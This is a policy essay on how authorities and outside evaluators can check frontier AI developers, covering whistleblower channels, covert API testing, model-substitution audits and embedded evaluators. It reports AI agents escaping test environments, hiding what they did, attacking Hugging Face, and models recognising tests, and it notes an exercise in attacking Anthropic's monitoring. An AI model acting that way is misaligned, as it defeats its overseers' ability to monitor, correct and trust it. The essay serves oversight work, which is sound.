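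Most of these are faults in documents, as one would expect when a regulator reads documents. Fixing them still matters for data protection, because the law requires companies to tell people what they do with personal data, and a clearer privacy notice partly meets that requirement. But a clearer safety report doesn't make a model safer unless the developer also changes how it tests or uses the model.

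The review also found, according to National Law Review, that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data. A company can reveal such ignorance in a written answer because it has no better answer to copy. Inspectors could apply this approach to safety by asking which internal systems a developer's monitoring doesn't cover. If the developer can't say, that reveals a problem even if it answered honestly.

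The results leave out X.AI, the company that might have looked worst. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) reports that the programme began with eleven developers, but the ICO paused its work with X.AI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the other ten keep their commitments. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* is more sceptical and raises the question of what happens when a very large company ignores the law.

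Voluntary reviews depend even more on what companies choose to provide. In February and March 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The companies answered a detailed questionnaire, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an automated summary. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

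METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These findings go well beyond improved paperwork, but they didn't come from the questionnaire alone, because METR had also tested models and drawn on an exercise in attacking Anthropic's monitoring.

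METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, but METR has also disclosed its limits. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information, and could redact what it had supplied. METR noted redactions only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

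The most serious of these limits is that a company can leave without the public ever learning that it took part, and a company with embarrassing answers has the most reason to leave. The EU's AI Office doesn't have this problem, because a company can't withdraw from a binding request for information. But the companies gave METR their internal models and the models' reasoning voluntarily, while a company under threat of a fine might have its lawyers share as little as possible.

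Neither review was designed to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), citing research by Homewood and colleagues, finds little evidence that anyone outside the companies currently provides assurance that they do. Homewood and colleagues propose outside compliance reviews to fill the gap, while Gomez and colleagues propose internal auditors who would work for the company but report to its board. Inspectors could later demand the auditors' reports, though managers who expect that may press the auditors to write less in them.

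Gomez and colleagues also point out that findings about a model go out of date faster than findings about how a company makes decisions. They cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. An authority that checked test records once a year would therefore find about three new models each time, two of which might already be obsolete.

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose indicate how much a few days of document checks can achieve. The lowest level takes several weeks or months, and auditors rely heavily on written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff to understand the company. The second takes at least several months, and auditors see samples of training and test logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and release checklists. They also repeat some of the company's tests.

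Even so, Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at these two levels can detect honest errors but are "less likely to be able to detect fraud". A quick document check allows less time than either, although an authority with legal powers can demand records that a private auditor might only be able to request.

Honest errors are still worth looking for. Anthropic didn't know that its test machines had an internet connection, and OpenAI accidentally rewarded models on their reasoning. In cases like these, the records are probably genuine, and an inspector could find the mistake by comparing them carefully. An inspector who suspects fraud should, where the law allows, send the first request to the cloud provider or an outside evaluator, before the developer learns which records the inspector plans to compare.

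## Do complaints and whistleblowers reveal what inspectors miss?

Employees see how a company works on ordinary days, so they can reveal deviations that inspectors would probably miss. Users and business customers can reveal much less, since they don't see how a developer trains a model or uses it internally. The European Union, California and New York have all made it easier for insiders to report. But none of the ten publicly known cases at AI developers came to light because an employee went to an authority.

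A company that complies only temporarily can fool an inspector who stays for two days, but not an engineer who saw a colleague switch the monitor back on the evening before the inspection. Staff may also know which report has a false date and which decision nobody recorded in the minutes.

Whistleblowers can't report what they haven't noticed, such as the internet connection on Anthropic's test machines. Someone who sees one odd event, as some OpenAI employees did in May 2026, may not know that it is part of something larger.

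### Three ways to report to the AI Office

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, such as ChatGPT | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | General-purpose models and those same AI systems | Yes, if the reporter wishes |
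| Downstream channel | Companies that build an AI system on another company's model | The duties on general-purpose models | No |

Almost anyone can use the complaints tool, including consumers, companies and public interest organisations, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out model providers' duties. A customer could complain that ChatGPT breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, but not that OpenAI skipped a safety test of the model behind it.

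Article 85 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance but doesn't oblige them to investigate.

Companies that build on another developer's model can complain about that model. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they have to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and email a signed form. Such a company would notice if the developer never supplied the technical documentation it needs, but would be unlikely to notice a skipped test. It might also hesitate to accuse a supplier that its product depends on.

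For deviations in training and internal use, the whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three. It launched at the end of November 2025 and is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, among others (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. This could make a vague report usable. If someone writes only that "the monitoring is a sham", the office can ask which system, on which dates, and who holds the log before the company learns of its interest.

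The AI Office can inspect premises after a complaint about an AI system, but not after a report about a model. A whistleblower who reports on a model would therefore mainly help the office make more specific requests. Instead of asking a developer how it monitors its agents, the office could demand the configuration history of one monitoring system for the first week of October, which a polished policy document would not provide.

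None of the three channels is designed for victims, although a victim discovered the Hugging Face attack. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's server during a test and the developer never reports it. The duty to report serious incidents falls under Articles 53 to 55, so the hospital can't use the complaints tool for that, and it can't use the downstream channel unless it builds on the developer's model. It could still write to the office or call the police, but a form for victims would cost little and might bring in reports that no employee would send.

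The Commission's pages on the three channels don't show how many reports have arrived or what the office did with them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the channels produce useful leads.

### What California protects

Reporting is riskier for employees than for customers, because employees can lose their jobs. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, describes two layers of protection in California.

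One legal protection for whistleblowers comes from SB 53, which covers employees who assess or manage risk at developers of the most advanced models. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting, or bind them by contract to stay silent, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company.

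The other layer is older and covers every employee in California who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with authority to investigate or correct it.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that SB 53 protects warnings about safety only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That is a serious gap for dangers that no rule covers. It matters less for deviations from a large developer's safety framework, because SB 53 makes the framework legally binding. An engineer who reports that the developer skipped a test its framework requires is reporting a breach of state law, and doesn't have to show that the risk was catastrophic.

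Whistleblowers have weaker protection where the framework is loosely worded, although the law requires only that they have reasonable cause to believe there was a breach.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, apparently discussing SB 53, says it prevents companies from forbidding employees to speak publicly. But the text that Kodama and Chen quote protects only reports to authorities and to people inside the company, so an employee who goes to a newspaper can't rely on it.

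Large developers also have to give these risk staff an anonymous way to report internally, and to update the reporter every month on the investigation. Internal reports may do more to correct deviations than any report to an authority, since managers can restore a safeguard the same day. The monthly updates also create a written record. If an inspector later finds five updates that list an investigation as "ongoing", the company can hardly claim that it didn't know about the problem.

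People in the United States who report to EU authorities appear to have weaker protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive began on 2 August 2026 to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, more than eight months after the Commission's whistleblower tool opened, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). But Kodama and Chen explain that the directive protects employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. California law might not protect an engineer in San Francisco who tells the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act. The state's general rule covers breaches of local, state and federal law, not EU law, and SB 53 names the attorney general and federal authorities but no foreign ones.

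The engineer might still have some protection if the same conduct broke Californian law, or if the employer had signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the competent authorities. Meta has not signed it. The engineer would do well to ask a lawyer before reporting, as Kodama and Chen advise, and perhaps to report to California as well.

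### New York's call for tips

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicly urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can use a confidential online portal.

On 17 November she announced a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency, known as ASSET. It appears to be the country's first state enforcement team that works only on AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The office was still hiring lawyers for the unit in late November, so specialists may not have been there to read the first tips.

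The RAISE Act doesn't apply until January 2027. Mondaq lists a state law on data security, the federal law against computer hacking and the attorney general's broad civil powers as possible grounds for action before then. These would be a good basis for acting on a report that an AI agent had broken into another company's server, but a poor one for acting on a report that a developer had skipped a safety test. The unit could still use the second report to decide where to look once the RAISE Act applies.

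The alert might change conduct even if few people respond to it. Mondaq advises companies to consider reviewing their development practices and incident reporting before anyone complains, and to make sure staff have a real way to raise concerns internally. It adds that a company that reasonably expects an investigation may have to preserve its documents. The alert therefore makes deleting logs legally riskier for a company with something to hide.

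### The federal bills

No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI employees. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Republican Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law.

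Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to illustrate why legal protection for whistleblowers matters. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model could escape its test environment and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that person. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception.

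The bill has not passed. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November.

In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance, because Congress normally passes that bill. But a Senate vote to begin debating it failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, for reasons unrelated to AI, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes a senator who expected the bill to be settled together with defence spending.

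The Great American AI Act, a broader draft from the House of Representatives, also includes whistleblower protections. Its sponsors have since split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that the package would turn the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules. If the package passed, the federal wording would matter even more because it might replace protections that employees in California already have.

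Any bill that fails to pass by early January must start again in the new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the Democrats won both chambers in November and seem eager to investigate AI companies, but that it is unclear what form their investigations will take.

### What a tip is worth to an inspector

An authority that receives a tip doesn't know whether it is true. How much the tip should change the authority's inspection plans depends on how much more common tips are at companies with safety deviations than at companies without them.

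Suppose 100 of 2,000 companies, or 5 percent, are deviating from a safety rule. (There are only a dozen or so important AI developers, so the 2,000 would have to be models or training runs, but the arithmetic is the same.) If the authority receives a tip about 30 percent of the deviating companies and 3 percent of the others, it has 30 true tips and 57 mistaken or malicious ones. If it then picks one of these 87 companies, the chance that the company is deviating is 30/87, or about 34 percent.

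Most of the tips are therefore wrong, but they are still very useful. If inspectors visited 87 companies at random, they would expect about four to be deviating. If they visited the 87 companies named in the tips, they would expect 30. It would be a bad mistake for an authority to dismiss its tips because two out of three were wrong.

The absence of a tip is much less informative. Of the 1,913 companies that nobody complained about, 70 (3.7 percent) are deviating, only a little below the original 5 percent. A lack of staff complaints is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer is safe.

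A further tip can help a lot if it is independent. In this example, tips are ten times as common at deviating companies, so each independent tip multiplies the odds of a deviation by ten. The odds start at 1 to 19, become 10 to 19 after one tip and 100 to 19 after two, a chance of about 84 percent. Tips from two colleagues who heard the same rumour are not independent.

Inspectors can also check a tip before acting on it. If follow-up questions eliminated 45 of the 57 wrong tips and only three of the 30 true ones, inspectors would need only 39 visits to reach 27 deviating companies. An anonymous inbox is therefore much better if it lets inspectors reply.

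The table shows what happens when people become more or less willing to report.

| Case | Tips at deviating companies | Tips at other companies | Chance that a tip is right | Deviating companies reported, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 3% | 34% | 30 |
| Fear silences two thirds of all reporters | 10% | 1% | 34% | 10 |
| Fear silences mainly people with true reports | 5% | 3% | 8% | 5 |
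| A reward brings in more reports of both kinds | 50% | 10% | 21% | 50 |

In the second row, two thirds of the useful tips have disappeared, but the share of tips that prove right is unchanged. An authority that judged its reporting channel by that share would not notice the loss. The third row may be closer to reality, because a company has more reason to punish a true report than a mistaken one.

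Inspectors can also learn from a tip where to look, which makes a visit more effective. In the earlier example where deviations were easy to conceal, inspectors who detected the concealment more often could secure compliance with fewer than half as many visits. An employee who tells them where the real log is could easily make that much difference.

Whistleblowing also makes a deception riskier when more people know about it. If each person who knows about a forgery has a 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that someone reports it is about 14 percent when three people know and about 64 percent when 20 do. A developer could reduce that risk by automating the forgery with a script written by two engineers.

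### Why people who know stay silent

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that existing law had offered him little protection. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

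An agreement can silence people even if a court would never enforce it against a report to the government. *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes a "chilling effect" from the alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. An engineer who reads that she may disclose nothing to anyone might not know that the law makes an exception. SB 53 addresses this by requiring developers to give covered employees clear notice of their rights, but developers needn't notify staff outside risk management, who may be the people running the training jobs.

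Retaliation is harder to prevent because it is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Colleagues who saw only the sequence of events may conclude that she was dismissed for objecting and keep quiet about their own concerns.

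Anonymity avoids the need to prove retaliation, but it works badly when few people know the secret. If only four engineers knew that a monitor was off, a company that learns of the report has four suspects. An inspection can also expose the reporter, because the AI Office has to tell the company what it is investigating and why. A visit about that monitor would lead the company to suspect the same four engineers.

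Random visits would help protect whistleblowers. If an authority inspects only after tips, the company can infer from any visit that somebody has talked. If half the visits are random and all begin with the same broad set of requests, the company can't be sure there was a tip. This is a good reason to keep some random unannounced inspections, even if inspectors find more deviations per visit when they follow tips. Random inspections also prevent a developer from avoiding all visits by frightening its staff into silence.

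Authorities could also pay whistleblowers for reports. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give them part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The federal bill offers no reward, though other American laws provide large ones, as the Ranbaxy case showed.

A share of a small fine would not sway a well-paid AI engineer. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, so a fifth of the maximum would be $200,000, about a tenth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A fifth of a €600 million fine in Europe would be €120 million, which would surely attract reports, including many weak ones. In the table's last row, the authority finds 20 more deviating companies with the reward, but it has to look into 240 tips instead of 87. With a few dozen staff, it might do better to focus on protecting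 people who already want to report.

### Reports that mislead, and concerns nobody writes down

Some reports will be wrong. An engineer may see a model in use without a test result and not know that another team ran the test. A company that builds on a developer's model may also compete with that developer, and a complaint is an easy way to burden a rival with questions. Asking for names and reasons discourages such complaints but also discourages frightened employees, so it makes sense for the AI Office to require names from companies but not from whistleblowers.

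An authority can limit the harm from a false report by treating it only as a reason to investigate. An anonymous claim that a test was faked should not be enough to fine a developer, but it can justify requiring the developer to produce the transcripts. Honest developers then lose some staff time, which is a real burden if tips are frequent, but much less than a full inspection would take.

Other reports are sincere but too general to guide an inspection. At the council's hearing in October 2026, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies. One of them, Jacob Coxon, said he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. Lawmakers may want to hear that, but an inspector can't check it. A less dramatic but specific report, such as "The team used the March model for a week before the biology test," is far more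 useful to an inspector.

The threat of whistleblowing can also leave inspectors with less complete records. If managers fear that an internal message will reach an attorney general, they may ask staff to raise safety concerns only in person, or to send them to a lawyer. The company's files would then contain fewer admitted problems, just as they would if it had become safer. Faults could also be forgotten, for example if an engineer tells only one colleague about a fault and that colleague later leaves.

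Rules on record-keeping can prevent part of this. A law can require a developer to log every safety concern and its response, and treat a missing log as a breach in itself. Inspectors could then privately ask ten engineers what concerns they had raised in the past six months and check the log for each one. If they found only four in ten of those concerns, they would know the log was badly incomplete, even if every entry was true.

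An authority also has to act on the complaints it receives, which the SEC failed to do with those about Madoff. At Upper Big Branch, the regulator had no recent complaints to act on, and a phone line would have helped the miners only if they had felt safe enough to use it.

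## Do live tests and permanent inspectors show more than a surprise visit?

Permanent inspectors can find more than surprise visitors, because they have time to learn how a developer's systems work and can test them repeatedly. Live tests through ordinary customer accounts are harder to prepare for than any visit, but they cover only the products a company sells. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work in their offices since March 2026, on terms each company negotiated for itself.

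### Testing as an ordinary customer

In a covert test, an official opens an account under another name, pays the normal price and uses the product. The company can't prepare for the test because it doesn't know which customer is the inspector. The test can show whether the company serves the model it advertises and whether its promised safeguards activate.

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot refuses 99 percent of requests for help with breaking into computer networks. If inspectors send 500 such requests, the chatbot should help with about five. If it helps with 15, the claim is almost certainly wrong for those requests, as chance alone would produce that result less than once in a thousand tests. The inspectors would need many accounts, since the developer may suspend any account that keeps sending such requests (which would show that another safeguard works). They should also decide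 beforehand which requests the claim covers, or the developer can object that the test requests were unusually hard.

Volkswagen's diesel cars show why an inspector's tests should look like ordinary customer use. The cars' software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then, so the cars were clean in the laboratory but much dirtier on the road. Testing them on a random date would have made no difference, because the software would still have recognised the test. Measurements taken on the road exposed the deception.

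A company that sells access to a language model could do something similar. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods for catching providers that secretly replace the advertised model with a cheaper one, including providers that compress the model, replace it for only some requests, or evade standard benchmark tests. A provider that recognises a benchmark can answer it with the advertised model, so the auditor accurately measures a model that customers don't receive.

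Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test whose questions follow no recognisable pattern, so the provider can't spot the test and cheat on it. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and compares its answers with the service's. In a simplified version, the genuine copy answers each question 99 times and the service answers once. The auditor scores all 100 answers and ranks the service's among them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so over 100 questions about ten of its answers should fall in the lowest ten ranks. If 30 do, the service is almost certainly running something else.

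An honest provider could fail a crude test for model substitution, because there are many legitimate ways to run the same model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for these differences. Its method detected a provider even when it substituted another model in only 10 percent of cases, using a few hundred requests that cost less than a dollar. It also kept false alarms within the intended limit on all 26 honest services tested. With so few services, though, the test might still exceed that limit at up to about 11 percent of honest ones. An authority should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to ask questions, not as grounds for a fine.

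The largest developers present a further obstacle. Anyone can download an open model for comparison, but only OpenAI has a genuine copy of OpenAI's models. An authority would need access to the version that passed the developer's safety tests, to record its answers and later compare them with what customers get. The developer mustn't see the questions, or it could recognise them when they were asked again. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that could prove which model is running, but providers would have to adopt it and accept some loss of performance.

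An inspector with a customer account can learn nothing about models that a developer uses only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, for example, that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also could not have caught most of the ten publicly known cases at AI developers, because those happened during internal tests or training.

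Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, so even a test of the right model may mislead.

### Two short stays in 2026

METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of an AI developer, and it found previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a one-off pilot, with a follow-up only tentatively planned.

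In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits after early versions of their report showed gaps. Being there helped them learn how OpenAI had compiled the data they were analysing and request a fuller set of transcripts. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review.

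Both companies had invited the evaluators, so neither stay tested how a developer would respond to inspectors it had not invited. The stays did show that outsiders can work on a developer's live systems without stopping the company's work. Developers might otherwise have cited that disruption as a reason to refuse.

### The promises of September and what followed

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but committed to much less.

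Negotiations were harder. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work.

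OpenAI followed a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the main terms of the pilots, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* covers Apollo's access.

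| Evaluator | Length or task | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture | METR decides, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Limited to that task | Anthropic has to approve publication |
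| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Agreed models, code, data and training results, and staff selected by OpenAI | Apollo decides on its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Transluce decides, but can't publish results on internal-only models |

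METR's role at Anthropic comes closest to that of a resident inspector. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

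*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that these arrangements fall short of what Altman promised in September. The published terms support that criticism, at least for Apollo and Transluce. METR will have more freedom because it can set its own priorities while examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report primarily to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to inspection.

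Money can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, for its work, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace.

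### What METR found in Anthropic's private report

A longer METR review at Anthropic shows what deep access can reveal about a published document. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had access to. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

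METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

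An inspector on a two-day surprise visit might have obtained the private report, but would hardly have had time to check whether its figures were sound. Surprise would also have added little, as long as Anthropic kept the private version on file.

The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is small compared with the uncertainty. The Indian Express reports a related METR estimate, based on benchmark scores, that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The public version's main fault was sounding more certain than the private one. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

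Readers have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He adds that METR's review began well before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it.

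### Why evaluators might stay

Charnock and colleagues accept the main argument for surprise visits, that evaluators who come on an unpredictable date can be more confident they are seeing normal conditions. But the vetting, secure devices and supervision make such visits expensive to arrange, and evaluators don't see what happens between them. They therefore recommend permanent evaluators, who can notice changes as they occur, check that a fix still works after the next update, and investigate an incident without first negotiating a new contract.

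Where this isn't yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues suggest a stopgap of regular reviews that last as long as the evaluators need, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Letting the developer choose the timing would be worse, since it might invite evaluators only when it expected a good result.

Permanent inspectors have an advantage partly because they do more tests. Suppose a developer has 50 internal AI systems, and the monitor on one of them is off for ten working days without leaving a trace in the logs. A team that arrives unannounced on one day a year and tests all 50 has a 4 percent chance of coming during the lapse (10 out of 250 working days). Permanent inspectors who test one system at random every working day have an 18 percent chance of testing the right one during the lapse (1 − 0.98^10). They also carry out five times as many tests over the year, which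 explains nearly all of the difference.

A better argument for permanent inspectors is that they know the company. An inspector who already knows how alerts reach the security team can test a change to that process in an afternoon, while a visitor might spend the first day finding out who receives the alerts. This advantage is greatest at companies whose systems change every few weeks, as those of AI developers do.

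However, stationing six permanent inspectors at each of a dozen developers would require 72 people, nearly twice as many as the 40 who worked on AI safety at the EU's AI Office. Few organisations are qualified to supply them, and stationing them at developers would leave fewer people to test models before release.

### How banks and nuclear plants do it

Permanent inspectors are common in several American industries. Charnock and colleagues report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant, and that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. A company can't slaughter an animal for food unless a federal inspector is present throughout. These precedents show that permanent inspection is feasible, but not whether it finds more than surprise visits would. Researchers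 have compared announced and unannounced visits to restaurants, but nobody has compared permanent inspectors with surprise visits in these industries.

Physical presence matters less in banking than at a nuclear plant. British bank regulators mostly work from their own offices, because they can examine records and question managers from there. An AI developer is more like a bank in this respect, because its most important systems are software. An official with secure remote access could test many of them without working on site, but would miss the conversations in the corridor.

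The legal powers are a more important difference. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes bank supervisors who can read internal documents, interview employees at all levels, evaluate products before launch and require changes when something worries them. METR can do much of the reading and interviewing at Anthropic, but it can't order the company to do anything. Wills proposes a law that would prohibit developers from certain activities without supervision, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, so a developer could no longer send its inspectors away.

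Such power carries the risks of official discretion, so *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* would allow it only where the purpose is important enough to justify those risks and no other kind of regulation could achieve it.

One danger is capture, in which supervisors become too deferential to the companies they oversee. Wills thinks the risk is especially high where companies can pay much more than the government, as AI developers can. A supervisor who hopes to work for the company has a reason to write a lenient report. American law therefore makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at banks they have supervised.

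Rotating inspectors deals with another cause of capture, the friendliness and habit that develop when the same people meet every day. The best measurement of familiarity's effect comes from Florida restaurants, where inspectors new to a place reported more violations than returning ones. AI developers are much harder to understand than restaurants, so rotation might help less there.

Rotation also takes time away from inspection. If a new resident needs three months to learn a developer's systems, moving everyone each year uses up a quarter of their time, while moving them every five years uses up only 5 percent. An authority could stagger the changes. Replacing one member of a six-person team every ten months gives each a five-year term and leaves five colleagues who know the company. Where people are too scarce to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff of the evaluating organisation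 who don't work at the developer could periodically review the residents' findings.

Private evaluators can be captured because they depend on companies for access, and rotating their staff wouldn't change that. METR takes no payment for its work, but it still needs companies to give it access. Public officials with a legal right of entry can return without a company's permission.

### Does a permanent presence make surprise unnecessary?

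Permanent inspectors don't seem to need surprise, since a developer can't prepare for an inspection that never stops. Even compliance that lasts only while inspectors are present would become useful. American hospitals had slightly lower mortality in the weeks when inspectors were there, so the improvement might last if the inspectors never left.

But staff can adapt to permanent inspectors in ways they can't adapt to a surprise visit. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. In finance, rules against using private messaging for work make this harder, but two traders can still talk in person, and a team at an AI developer that wants to use an untested model could agree on it over lunch.

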